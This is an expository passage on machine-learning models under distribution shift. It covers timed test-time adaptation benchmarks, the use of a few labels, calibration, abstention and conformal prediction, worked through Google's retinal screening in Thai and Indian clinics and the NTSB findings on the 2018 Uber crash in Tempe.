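Resetting works because ETA learns quickly and deteriorates more slowly. Its accuracy peaked after about 12,500 pictures, or 200 steps. The reset interval hardly mattered in a separate test, where accuracy was 46.0% with a reset every 500 steps, 46.7% with 1,000 and 46.4% with 2,000. However, EATA did slightly better than resetting on two of nine network designs on the medium stream, and one design did better on the hard stream without any adaptation than with RDumb.

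*Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) objects that accuracy drops sharply after each reset and that one fixed interval is unlikely to suit every case. The averages in the table already include those drops, so they are acceptable for someone sorting an archive. They matter more when the timing of errors is important. A car that reset its model in thick fog would briefly lose its adjustment to fog, although it would be no worse off than a car that had never adapted.

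### A stream that doesn't wait

Adaptation also takes time, and all the tests so far held back each batch until the model had finished the previous one. In *Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Under Computational Time Constraints*, Alfarra, Itani and colleagues (2024) present images at a constant rate, as fast as the unadapted model can process them. A method that takes k times as long as the unadapted model adapts to only one batch in k. The most recently adapted version of the model makes predictions for the batches in between, without learning from them. Unlike streaming accuracy, this test scores each prediction against the image it was made from, so it does not account for movement in the scene.

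Tent took three times as long as the unadapted model. MEMO, which adapts to each picture by comparing altered copies of it, took 54 times as long. DDA, which uses an image generator to clean up each picture, took 810 times as long. ImageNet-C has about 780 batches for each kind of damage, so DDA would process roughly one batch in the time the unadapted model takes to process them all. The table gives the average error on ImageNet-C at the most severe level.

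| Method | Error without a time limit | Error on the timed stream |
|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 82.0% | 82.0% |
| New statistics only | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| SHOT | 59.9% | 59.1% |
| Tent | 57.3% | 61.6% |
| SAR | 56.2% | 63.4% |
| CoTTA | 61.5% | 68.0% |
| EATA | 52.0% | 55.6% |
| MEMO | 76.3% | 81.9% |
| DDA | 64.4% | 82.0% |

SHOT, a 2020 method that makes each prediction more confident while spreading the predictions as a whole across the classes, overtook SAR, from 2023. EATA stayed in first place because it needs little computation to select which pictures to skip. SAR also skips pictures, but its additional calculations make it slower.

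Missing some batches can even help. When Alfarra and colleagues ran all the kinds of damage in sequence without a restart, Tent and SHOT overfitted to the early ones in the untimed test. They overfitted less on the timed stream, where they learned from fewer batches.

### Tempora's three measures

Alfarra and colleagues' main test doesn't count the computing resources needed to run a second copy of the model on missed batches, which a small device may not have. It also rounds times up, so if batches arrive every 100 ms, a method that takes 101 ms misses half of them, as does one that takes 200 ms. Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo (2026), in *Tempora*, dropped the second copy and the rounding, and expressed every time limit in milliseconds or seconds. They tested nine methods with a ResNet-50 on one graphics card, where the unadapted model takes about 39 ms for a batch of 64 pictures.

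Their first measure, discrete utility, is for data that arrives on a fixed schedule, as from a surveillance camera. The system holds the newest batch in memory until it is free and loses any older batch that is still waiting. Lost batches count as wrong:

discrete utility = availability × accuracy on served batches

Availability is the share of batches that the system serves. The unadapted model serves all of them with accuracy a₀, so a method with availability α beats it only if its accuracy on served batches is above a₀/α. A method that serves half the batches must be twice as accurate on them to match the unadapted model. This is impossible when the unadapted model is more than 50% accurate. On brightened pictures, for example, its accuracy is 59.1%, so the method would need an accuracy of 118%.

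When batches arrived every 39.9 ms, which left almost no spare time, Tent served 41.2% of them. Averaged over all kinds of damage, it needed 18.2/0.412 = 44.2% accuracy on those batches to break even, but it reached 40.3%, for a utility of 16.6%. Re-estimating the statistics, which adds only about 2 ms per batch, served 97.2% of the batches. Its accuracy was lower, at 31.7%, but its utility was higher, at 30.8%.

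The second measure, continuous utility, is for a person who sends the next batch as soon as the last answer arrives. The system skips nothing, but late answers lose value. If adaptation makes the user wait d milliseconds longer than the unadapted model's standard time λ, the answer's accuracy is multiplied by

κ = 1 / [1 + d/(T − λ)]

T is the total waiting time at which an answer has lost half its value. With λ = 39.9 ms and T = 100 ms, Tent's extra wait of about 57 ms gives κ = 1/(1 + 57/60.1), or 51%. With T = 50 ms, κ is 15%. Tent delivers its predictions in 41 ms, so nearly all of the extra wait is the 56 ms it then spends updating the model, which delays the next batch.

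The third measure, amortised utility, is for a device with a fixed allowance of extra computing time, such as a drone that must save its battery. The model adapts until it has used up the allowance and then stays as it is:

amortised utility = β × accuracy while adapting + (1 − β) × accuracy afterwards

where β is the share of batches on which the model adapts. The table gives results under the strictest setting for each measure: batches every 39.9 ms, a half-value time of 50 ms, and an allowance of one second for each kind of damage.

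| Method | Time per batch | Accuracy without a time limit | Discrete utility | Continuous utility | Amortised utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 38.7 ms | 18.2% | 18.2% | 18.2% | 18.2% |
| New statistics only | 41.1 ms | 31.7% | 30.8% | 28.4% | 31.7% |
| Tent | 97.1 ms | 42.9% | 16.6% | 6.5% | 0.8% |
| ETA | 97.7 ms | 48.4% | 18.7% | 7.2% | 0.9% |
| SHOT-IM | 121.0 ms | 42.4% | 13.5% | 4.7% | 32.2% |
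| CMF | 160.1 ms | 49.1% | 11.5% | 3.8% | 0.5% |
| SAR | 195.2 ms | 44.1% | 7.8% | 2.7% | 0.4% |

The very low amortised scores occur because the network switches from the statistics of each batch to a running average when the allowance runs out, after about 20 batches. The running average has not yet settled by then, so accuracy drops to 0.1%. SHOT-IM, a variant of SHOT, avoids this by keeping the training statistics. A developer could presumably also avoid it by computing new statistics for every batch after the freeze, so this failure looks easier to fix than the delays.

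Sreeram and colleagues made 240 timed comparisons, testing 15 kinds of damage under 16 timing conditions each (five arrival rates, five half-value times and six allowances). CMF, a 2024 method, was the most accurate on 10 of the 15 kinds of damage without a time limit. It lost 211 of the 240 timed comparisons, and in 79 it did worse than no adaptation. ETA won 103, though it had not come first on any kind of damage without a time limit.

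The strictest settings favour methods that need little computation almost by design, since they leave no time for slower ones. The usual rankings return when methods have more time. The timed and untimed rankings had an average correlation of 0.97 when batches arrived at a quarter of the maximum rate, compared with −0.19 at the full rate. But the same graphics card can serve fewer surveillance cameras at the slower rate, about 13 instead of 53 by the researchers' calculation. The experiments reset each method between kinds of damage, so they don't test time pressure on the long streams where many methods collapse.

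### Asking for a few labels

In active test-time adaptation, a person occasionally supplies a correct label, which can break the cycle of a model training on its own mistakes. Most such methods require at least one label in every batch. The method in *WISE-ATTA* (Huzaifa, Schönherr and Eisenhofer, 2026) also selects which batches to label.

WISE-ATTA first counts the confident predictions in a batch. It requests a label if the count is high compared with recent batches, on the reasoning that a correction helps more when the model is already roughly adjusted to the conditions. The threshold falls when the system has used fewer labels than its budget allows and rises when it has used more. Within the chosen batch, it selects the picture whose prediction differs most from that of a slowly updated copy of the model, because its prediction is still changing.

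The researchers ran the methods through all the kinds of damage in ImageNet-C without a restart, in batches of 64 pictures:

| Method | Labels per batch | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Tent | 0 | 70.9% |
| CoTTA | 0 | 69.8% |
| SAR | 0 | 60.7% |
| ETA | 0 | 56.9% |
| HILTTA | 3 | 53.7% |
| WISE-ATTA | 0.5 | 54.2% |
| WISE-ATTA | 1 | 53.3% |

With an average of half a label per batch, the error was 2.7 points lower than with ETA, the best method without labels. Choosing which batches to label accounts for only part of this improvement. Spreading the same number of labels evenly over the stream, with the same rule for choosing pictures, gave an error of 54.9%.

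The labels also have to arrive quickly, because methods of this kind get much worse when labels come late, as Huzaifa and colleagues report. A camera taking 30 pictures a second fills a batch of 64 in about two seconds, so half a label per batch means one label about every four seconds. That rules out having a person label pictures for a moving car, but an ecologist sorting stored camera-trap pictures could pause the stream until the label is ready.

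The method may also save computing time. In a test on drawings and other renditions, where a fifth of the batches had labels, updating the model only on those batches raised the average error by just 0.1 points. However, the researchers did not measure how long the method took to run.

### Testing a model that keeps changing

Tent changes a model's parameters during use, so a test before release covers only the first version. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues describe Tent as yielding "a new model with every update". A system that processes a million pictures in batches of 64 would therefore go through more than 15,000 versions. Two cars that leave the factory with identical software would soon run different models, because they drive on different streets. Even methods that update only the normalization statistics, and leave the learned parameters unchanged, make the prediction for one picture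 depend on the others in its batch.

The developer can still test the adaptation procedure by running it on many streams of images and recording the worst results as well as the average. The streams have to be at least as long as the period of use, since ETA passed a test on 750,000 pictures and failed on 7.5 million. They should also return to ordinary conditions at the end. When Alfarra and colleagues ended their sequence with undamaged photographs, some methods had become considerably worse on them.

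Entropy minimisation makes monitoring during use harder, because many systems pass a case to a person when the model's confidence is low. Tent raises confidence whether or not the answers are right, and a collapsed model is extremely confident, so a confidence threshold chosen for the original model may miss almost every error. Comparing the adapted model's answers with those of a frozen copy of the original would reveal a collapse, but would require running two models.

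Scheduled resets limit how far the system can drift from the version that passed the test. They also give investigators a known starting point. If the system stores the pictures it has received since the last reset, investigators can rebuild the exact model that made a mistake by replaying at most 1,000 batches.

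## Eye screening in Thai clinics and the option to decline an image

Tent and similar methods adapt a model to unfamiliar images. A system can also abstain, declining to answer and passing the case to a person or a fallback. Google's eye-screening system abstained on some images in Thai clinics, which made things harder for nurses and patients.

The system looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the blood vessels at the back of the eye that can cause blindness without early treatment. According to *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019), Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists, half of whom work in Bangkok. Most patients live at least 100 km from the provincial hospitals where ophthalmologists usually practise.

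### Eleven clinics and their photographs

In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) studied how nurses at 11 clinics used the system. They visited regularly over eight months to watch eye screenings and interview the nurses.

Before Google's system arrived, nurses photographed each patient's retina and e-mailed an ophthalmologist the pictures that looked normal, in batches covering several weeks. Beede and colleagues report that replies typically took another one to two weeks. Some nurses sent suspicious pictures by instant message, and those replies usually took days. MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020) reports that the whole process could take up to ten weeks. Google's system could in principle give a result in less than ten minutes.

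In practice, the system rejected more than a fifth of the pictures. Its developers had trained it on high-quality scans and set it to reject any picture below a quality threshold, but nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Patients with a rejected picture had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for anyone without a car or paid time off. Nurses spent time retaking or editing pictures, and some were frustrated because they believed the rejected ones showed no disease. The system also had to upload every picture, and one nurse said a slow connection had limited the clinic to ten patients in two hours.

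A quality threshold serves a medical purpose because a blurred or dark area can hide signs of disease. But earlier tests gave little indication of how often pictures would fail it. The 2019 study of Thai patients, for example, measured accuracy only on 25,326 "gradable" pictures. This omission is common. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* (2025) cites a review in which about 31 studies of such systems left ungradable pictures out of their results.

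During the study, the researchers changed the procedure so that eye specialists reviewed rejected pictures alongside the patient's medical records, and a rejection no longer led automatically to a referral (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*).

### Later results from Thailand and India

A larger study, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022), tested the system's accuracy at nine Thai primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. It included 7,651 patients, and regional retina specialists checked every picture as a safeguard. The system detected 91.4% of cases of vision-threatening disease, compared with 84.8% for the specialists. Both correctly cleared about 95% of patients without it. The clinics referred 31.5% of patients because of disease, poor eyesight or ungradable pictures.

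The best evidence on rejections comes from India, where the same system had screened more than 600,000 people. For *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (2025), Brant, Singh and colleagues had ophthalmologists grade a random sample of 4,537 photographs from 45 sites. Among gradable photographs, the system identified 97.0% of the severe cases and graded the rest as moderate, which still led to a referral. These figures may slightly overstate its accuracy, because the sample included only photographs on which all three graders reached a consensus.

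The system rejected 947 of the photographs (20.9%), while the ophthalmologists found 596 (13.1%) ungradable, so the ophthalmologists could grade at least 351 of the photographs the system rejected. The system rejected 32.5% of photographs from patients over 60 and 14.9% of those from younger patients. Brant and colleagues suggest cloudy lenses and pupils that did not open fully as possible causes.

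Results for one system do not carry over to others. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (2025) compared several systems in India, which detected between 60% and 98% of disease and cleared between 14% and 96% of healthy patients.

Screening has continued to expand. Google (2025) announced a plan with the company Perceptra to screen a million underserved people in Thailand. Hassidim and Chou (2026) report in *Google Research at The Check Up* that the system had carried out over a million screenings in India, Thailand and Australia by March 2026, but they give no rejection rate. The Thai news site Sanook (2026) reports that in November 2026 Thailand's health ministry set a target of expanding AI-supported retinal screening from 2 million to 4 million people.

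### Poor pictures and unfamiliar ones

A model can be uncertain because the photograph lacks information, which researchers call aleatoric uncertainty. If blur hides the spot where a small bleed would be, the photograph could come from a healthy eye or a diseased one, and more training would not help the model tell which. The remedy is to take a better photograph. In India, staff took up to three photographs per eye and used drops to widen the pupils if none was gradable.

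Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned. For example, a sharp photograph may show a rare disease that was missing from the training data. A second photograph would not reduce this uncertainty, but training on examples of the disease would.

One way to separate the two is an ensemble, a group of models that developers train separately from different random starting points and whose predictions they average. Entropy, the measure of indecision that Tent minimises, then splits into two parts:

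entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the models' own predictions + disagreement between models

If two models each give a blurred photograph a 50% chance of showing disease, their average prediction has an entropy of 0.69, and none of it comes from disagreement between them. If one model gives another photograph a 99% chance and the other gives it 1%, the average prediction has the same entropy, but each model's own entropy is only 0.06, so disagreement accounts for the remaining 0.63. The clinic should retake the first photograph and send the second to a specialist. This method can miss errors, because models trained on the same data can all make the same confident mistake.

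The rejections in India probably had more than one cause. Ophthalmologists could grade at least 351 of the photographs, so missing information can't fully explain those rejections. Google's system uses a separate model to judge whether a picture is gradable, and its developers set a strict threshold to protect the accuracy of the grades. A check of picture quality does little to catch unfamiliar content, since a sharp photograph of a rare disease would pass.

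### Calibration

To decide which images to decline, a system must estimate how likely each answer is to be wrong. It usually does this from the model's confidence, the probability the model gives its first choice. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct.

The most common measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts N pictures into groups by confidence and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of pictures n_b in each group b:

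ECE = sum over groups of (n_b/N) × |accuracy of group b − average confidence of group b|

The table shows an invented model that has graded 1,000 retinal photographs.

| Confidence | Pictures | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 200 | 60% | 55% | 5 points | 1.0 |
| 70–90% | 300 | 80% | 70% | 10 points | 3.0 |
| 90–100% | 500 | 96% | 90% | 6 points | 3.0 |

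The ECE is 7 points. A low ECE does not prove that the confidence is useful. This model is right 77% of the time overall, so if it gave every picture a confidence of 77%, its ECE would be zero, but the confidence would not help anyone find the model's errors. A model that is overconfident on dark photographs and underconfident on bright ones may also look well calibrated on the two together, because the calibration errors can cancel out.

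*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) compared many methods of estimating uncertainty as distribution shift increased step by step, using ImageNet-C among other tests. Calibration generally got worse as the shift grew, and good calibration on familiar data did not guarantee good calibration on shifted data. For example, temperature scaling worked well on familiar data but fell behind other methods under strong shift. It divides a model's raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities, and developers choose the constant that gives the best calibration on held-out pictures. Under strong shift, the model made more errors but the constant stayed the same.

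Ensembles did best overall, and their advantage tended to grow as the shift increased. Ovadia and colleagues found that about five networks could be enough. But ensembles also became less reliable under strong shift, and running five networks takes about five times as much computation as running one.

Calibration is still a problem in newer models. The vision-language model that Erol tested was overconfident, and the wildlife model's confidence did not reliably predict its accuracy at new cameras.

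### How many pictures to decline

A system that abstains needs two scores. Coverage is the share of photographs it answers, and risk is the error rate on those answers. Raising the confidence threshold usually lowers both. Suppose each referral of a declined photograph costs $20 in travel, lost wages and specialist time, and always leads to the right diagnosis. The table shows the total cost for the 1,000 invented photographs at three thresholds and three possible average costs of a wrong answer.

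| Rule | Coverage | Errors | Risk | Total if an error costs $40 | Total at $60 | Total at $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 100% | 230 | 23% | $9,200 | $13,800 | $23,000 |
| Decline below 70% confidence | 80% | 140 | 17.5% | $9,600 | $12,400 | $18,000 |
| Decline below 90% confidence | 50% | 50 | 10% | $12,000 | $13,000 | $15,000 |
| Refer everyone | 0% | 0 | – | $20,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |

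Each rule that uses the model is cheapest at one of the three prices, so the best threshold depends on the costs as well as on the model. In general, a system should decline a picture when

probability of error × cost of an error > cost of a referral

This rule produces wrong decisions when confidence is poorly calibrated. If an error costs $80, the system should decline any picture with more than a 25% chance of error. The middle group's average confidence of 80% implies a 20% chance of error, so a developer who trusted it would let the system answer. The actual error rate is 30%, so answering those 300 pictures costs $1,200 more than referring them.

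The change Beede and colleagues made in Thailand lowered the cost of declining an image, since having a specialist review an existing image costs less than a patient's journey. If the change cut that cost from $20 to $10, and an error cost $60, the best threshold in the table would move from 70% to 90%. The system could then decline more images and make fewer errors. However, Thailand has few specialists, which limits how many images they can review.

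A referral does not always lead to a diagnosis. AI-supported screening brought more patients to specialists in Tanzania and Rwanda, but many still did not go. LSHTM's *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care* (2026) describes a trial with 2,378 people in Tanzania. Among those with disease that called for a referral, 35.9% saw a specialist within eight weeks after AI-supported screening, compared with 18.2% after standard screening. *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases* (2026) reports that immediate AI-supported results raised attendance from 39.6% to 51.5% in Rwanda.

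If the 500 patients whose pictures were declined at the 90% threshold attended at the Tanzanian rate of 35.9%, about 320 would go unexamined. About 12 of those would have severe disease if it were as common as in the Indian sample (3.7%). Patients whose pictures gave no result might be less likely to attend than patients who had been told they were ill, and the disease may be more or less common among them. A study that reports only the risk for pictures that gave a result does not count these patients.

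### Detecting unfamiliar content

The simplest method of out-of-distribution detection flags images on which the model has low confidence. It can fail because the probabilities of the known answers must add up to 100%, even when none of them is right. If a photograph of an unknown disease gets a raw score of 8 for "severe retinopathy" and 2 for "healthy", a model with only those two answers converts the scores into 99.8% confidence in severe retinopathy.

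Another method uses the list of features that the network computes just before its answer. It measures how far a new picture's features z lie from the average features μ_c of the training pictures in each class c:

distance = smallest value over all classes of √[(z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)]

The matrix Σ describes how much the features normally vary. With a single feature, the formula reduces to the number of standard deviations between the picture and the nearest class average.

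Suppose healthy retinas average 10 on some feature, with a standard deviation of 2, and the system flags any image more than 3 standard deviations from that average. A new camera with a warmer light gives a healthy retina a value of 17, which is 3.5 standard deviations away, so the system flags a harmless change. A small tumour of a kind absent from the training data shifts the feature only to 11, because the rest of the retina looks normal. That is 0.5 standard deviations away, so the system misses the tumour. A network learns whatever features helped it in training, and these may not be the ones that matter to a doctor.

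Ordinary tests of these detectors can miss the first kind of mistake because they measure only how well a detector separates familiar pictures from pictures of new classes. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a large benchmark, adds a "full-spectrum" test that also includes altered pictures of the known classes, such as damaged photographs and artistic renditions, which the detector should accept. All the methods in the benchmark had significant difficulty with this test. Data augmentation improved detection in both kinds of test.

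When unfamiliar content is rare, false alarms can far outnumber correct flags. Suppose 10 of 1,000 photographs show an unknown disease, and a detector flags 80% of those and 5% of the rest. It raises about 58 flags, of which 8 are correct. If a new camera pushes the false-alarm rate to 30%, the detector raises about 305 flags for the same 8 cases, and the clinic would then refer nearly a third of its patients, mostly because of the camera.

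### Sets of answers with a guarantee

Conformal prediction replaces a model's single answer with a set of answers, and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. It works with any model, including a badly calibrated one. For a 90% guarantee, a developer could proceed as follows:

1. Collect 999 photographs that the model has not trained on, with the correct grade for each.
2. Give each photograph a score, equal to 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the correct grade. A high score means that the model did badly.
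3. Sort the scores and take the 900th from the bottom, which is (999 + 1) × 0.9. Suppose it is 0.85.
4. For each new patient, include every grade whose score would be at most 0.85, which means every grade with a probability of at least 15%.

Suppose the model gives a patient a 60% chance of no disease, 25% of mild disease and 10% of moderate disease. The set is "none or mild". The Indian programme refers patients starting at moderate disease, so this patient would not need a referral. Another patient gets 45% for mild and 40% for moderate. That set is "mild or moderate", which includes grades on both sides of the referral threshold and is a natural reason to pass the image to a specialist.

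The guarantee follows from the rank of the new patient's score. If the patient comes from the same source as the other 999, the score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the sorted list. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 900, in which case the set contains the correct grade.

The argument no longer holds under distribution shift. In a clinic with poor lighting, the model may assign lower probabilities to the correct grades, so that 25% of patients score above 0.85. The sets then contain the right grade for only 75% of patients, and the procedure does not detect the change. Under pure covariate shift, a developer can restore the guarantee by weighting the 999 photographs to resemble those from the new clinic, if the right weights are known. These weights are hard to estimate for data with as many dimensions as a photograph, a problem that *Conformal Inference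 under High-Dimensional Covariate Shifts via Likelihood-Ratio Regularization* (2025) addresses.

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed a method that needs no knowledge of the shift. It adjusts the target after every patient:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ × (α − errₜ)

Here α is the developer's target miss rate, αₜ is the rate the procedure uses for patient t, and errₜ is 1 if the set missed the correct grade and 0 otherwise. The step size γ controls how fast the method reacts. With α = 0.1, γ = 0.005 and a current αₜ of 0.1, a miss lowers the next value to 0.0955, which makes the next sets larger. A correct set raises it to 0.1005, which makes them slightly smaller. One miss therefore offsets nine correct sets, and the procedure settles where about one set in ten misses.

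Gibbs and Candès prove that this holds for any sequence of patients, however the conditions change. After T patients, the miss rate differs from α by at most

[max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ] / (γ × T)

With α₁ = 0.1, the limit is 181/T. After 10,000 patients, the miss rate must be between 8.2% and 11.8%. After 1,000 patients, about as many as one of the Thai nurses screened on her own, it could still be as high as 28%. These are worst cases, and actual rates should usually be closer to the target. A larger step size γ tightens the limit but makes the set sizes vary more. Gibbs and Candès's follow-up, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), tunes γ during use.

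### What a patient can conclude from it

*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes the adaptive guarantee as weaker than the original one because it holds only on average over the stream of data. It does not guarantee a 90% chance that the next patient's set will contain the correct grade. A procedure could meet it by listing every possible grade for nine out of every ten patients and no grade for the tenth. More realistically, most of the sets that omit the correct grade could occur in the week after a camera's light fails, before the sets have grown large enough.

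The misses can also disproportionately affect the patients who most need a correct answer, and even the original guarantee does not prevent this. Suppose 3.7% of patients have severe disease. If the sets include the right grade for 92% of the other patients but only 40% of those with severe disease, they still include it for 90.1% of patients overall. A developer can calibrate separately for each grade or age group, but this requires enough labelled photographs of each, and a random sample of 1,000 patients would include only about 37 with severe disease.

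The adaptive method also needs the correct grade for each patient soon after the prediction. In the Thai accuracy study, specialists checked every picture and could have supplied these grades, but routine screening is supposed to spare them that work. If they grade only the pictures that the system passes to them, the update will never count the cases that the system missed in patients it sent home.

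Declining an image is also easier in a clinic than on the road. A nurse can take another photograph or ask a specialist, whereas a car that warns its driver about an impaired camera keeps moving until the driver responds.

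## The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a car that Uber was using to test an automated driving system hit Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She died at the scene. The system relied on the woman in the driver's seat to deal with emergencies, but she was looking at her phone. The car, a modified Volvo XC90, was travelling at 44 mph (71 km/h) when its radar detected Herzberg about 107 metres away, 5.6 seconds before the impact. It hit her at 39 mph (63 km/h).

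The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in detail in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The report includes the labels the system gave Herzberg and the paths it predicted for her. The system detected her early, but it never predicted that she would walk across the road.

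### Six seconds of changing labels

The car had one lidar, eight radars and 11 cameras. Its software combined their data to label each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", which meant unknown. It then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions, known as its tracking history, and from a goal that depended on its label. For example, an object labeled "vehicle" in a traffic lane usually got the goal of driving along that lane.

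Herzberg started from the median on the car's left. To reach the car's lane, she had to cross the space where two turning lanes began and then the left through lane.

| Time before impact | Car's speed | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 44.3 mph | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 s | 44.6 mph | Other (lidar, as in all later rows) | Standing still |
| 4.2 s | 44.8 mph | Vehicle | Standing still |
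| 3.9 s | 44.8 mph | Vehicle | Along the left through lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | 44.7 mph | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and moving along the left through lane |
| 2.6 s | 44.6 mph | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 s | 44.6 mph | Bicycle | Along the left through lane |
| 1.5 s | 43.8 mph | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 s | 43.2 mph | Bicycle | In the car's lane |
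| 0.2 s | 40.5 mph | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her to the right. By 1.2 seconds, that was no longer possible, and the software recognised an emergency. The car lost some speed in the last seconds only because it was due to turn right at the next junction.

### How a new label erased her movement

Whenever an object's label changed, the software stopped using its tracking history and treated the object as if it had just appeared. That left a single position, which gives no information about speed. The software also assigned no goal to objects labelled "other". It treated them as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path.

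At 4.2 seconds before impact, for example, Herzberg's label changed from "other" to "vehicle", and the software predicted that she would stand still. By 3.9 seconds, it had enough history to predict movement, but along the lane, as for a car. The label then changed again, and the software discarded its history of her movement. When the label became "bicycle", the software again predicted that she would stand still at 2.6 seconds and move along the lane at 2.5 seconds.

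The simple forecasting used with the streaming accuracy benchmark extends an object's past movement in a straight line. With the lost history, it could have predicted the collision almost four seconds ahead, if the position measurements were good enough. As a rough calculation, Herzberg was about 3 metres from the median kerb 5.6 seconds before the collision. At 3.9 seconds, she had just entered the left through lane, which began about 6 metres from the kerb, so she was walking at about 1.8 metres per second. In another 3.9 seconds at that speed, she would be about 13 metres from the kerb, inside the car's lane, which ran from about 10 to 14 metres.

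Keeping the history might not have been enough on its own, because the software predicted movement along the lane even when a label did not change. The label "pedestrian" might not have been enough either, because the software assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing the road only near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, it could predict a crossing from a person's measured movement, but only if the person kept the label "pedestrian".

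Uber could have foreseen that people would cross away from a crosswalk. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, its operators told investigators that they routinely met such pedestrians, and its training prepared operators for them. The NTSB concluded that Uber had not adequately managed a risk it should have anticipated.

The NTSB does not explain why the labels kept changing. One plausible reason is that a person pushing a bicycle has features of two classes, so a small change in angle or distance can change the label. Tests that score each frame separately don't measure how much harm these changes do. If a detector labels a person "bicycle" in five of ten frames and "pedestrian" in the other five, its accuracy is 50% whether the label changes once or from every frame to the next. Software like Uber's would erase the tracking history once in the first case and nine times in the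 second.

### One second without braking

Uber's software defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or a jerk (the rate at which braking builds up) above 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software held back braking for one second, which Uber called action suppression. During that second, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the operator could take over.

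Uber said it had introduced the delay because it was concerned that false alarms would cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. Sudden braking can cause a rear-end collision. Other vehicles had hit Uber's self-driving test cars from behind in 25 of the 37 crashes and incidents recorded over the previous 18 months, although the NTSB does not report how many of these followed a false alarm.

If the danger remained after one second, the software braked as hard as its limits allowed, but only if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and began to slow the car gradually. It would not brake hard just to reduce the speed of an impact.

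At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car's speed v was 43.2 mph, or 19.3 metres per second. With constant braking a, the stopping distance is

v²/(2a) = 19.3²/(2 × 7) = 27 metres

At 19.3 m/s, the car would cover 23 metres in the remaining 1.2 seconds. It could not have stopped in that distance within the software's limits, even by braking immediately at 7 m/s².

The limit on jerk made this much worse. At 5 m/s³, braking takes 7/5 = 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum, longer than the time left. The table gives the results of four ways of braking from 1.2 seconds before impact, with no suppression.

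| Braking | Stopping distance | Speed after 23 metres |
|---|---|---|
| Rising at 5 m/s³ to 7 m/s² (limits at the time) | 40 metres | 34 mph |
| Rising at 20 m/s³ to 7 m/s² (with Uber's later jerk limit) | 30 metres | 22 mph |
| 7 m/s² at once | 27 metres | 16 mph |
| 9 m/s² at once (what the car and road surface allowed) | 21 metres | 0 mph |

No brake reaches full force instantly, so the last two rows are theoretical. The first row suggests that removing the one-second delay alone would have lowered the impact speed only from 39 to about 34 mph. The jerk limit accounted for more of the lost braking.

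With a correct prediction slightly earlier, the car could have stopped without emergency braking. At 2.5 seconds before impact, the software predicted that a bicycle would continue along the next lane. The car was then roughly 47 metres from the point of impact and needed about 42 metres to stop within both limits.

A car can also avoid a pedestrian without stopping, if it slows enough for her to walk clear. The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, but Uber's software switched it off when driving because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo simulated the crash with its system on, using 20 variations of how Herzberg walked. The system braked 1.4 seconds before impact, avoiding her in 17 variations and cutting the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked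 perfectly. The British organisation Thatcham Research tested a real car of the same model with a moving dummy, and also found that the system avoided the dummy or greatly reduced the impact speed.

### The operator, the company and the cameras

The NTSB named the distraction of the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, as the probable cause of the crash. She was streaming a television show on her phone throughout the trip and spent about a third of the driving time looking down. She looked down six seconds before the impact and looked up again about one second before it. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond in time.

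Uber contributed to the crash by assessing risks inadequately, supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about automation complacency, people's tendency to stop paying attention to a system that rarely fails. About five months before the crash, it had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

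According to Fortune (2019), a prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. WSIU's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that Vasquez accepted a plea agreement with three years of supervised probation.

The handover was weak partly because the operator was distracted, but also because of how the system was designed. Uber's software relied on her in an emergency but did not alert her when action suppression began, and the alarm sounded only 0.2 seconds before impact. The nurse using the eye-screening system in Thailand at least knew when it had declined a photograph, whereas even an attentive operator in Uber's car could not have known that the software had detected an emergency and was withholding braking.

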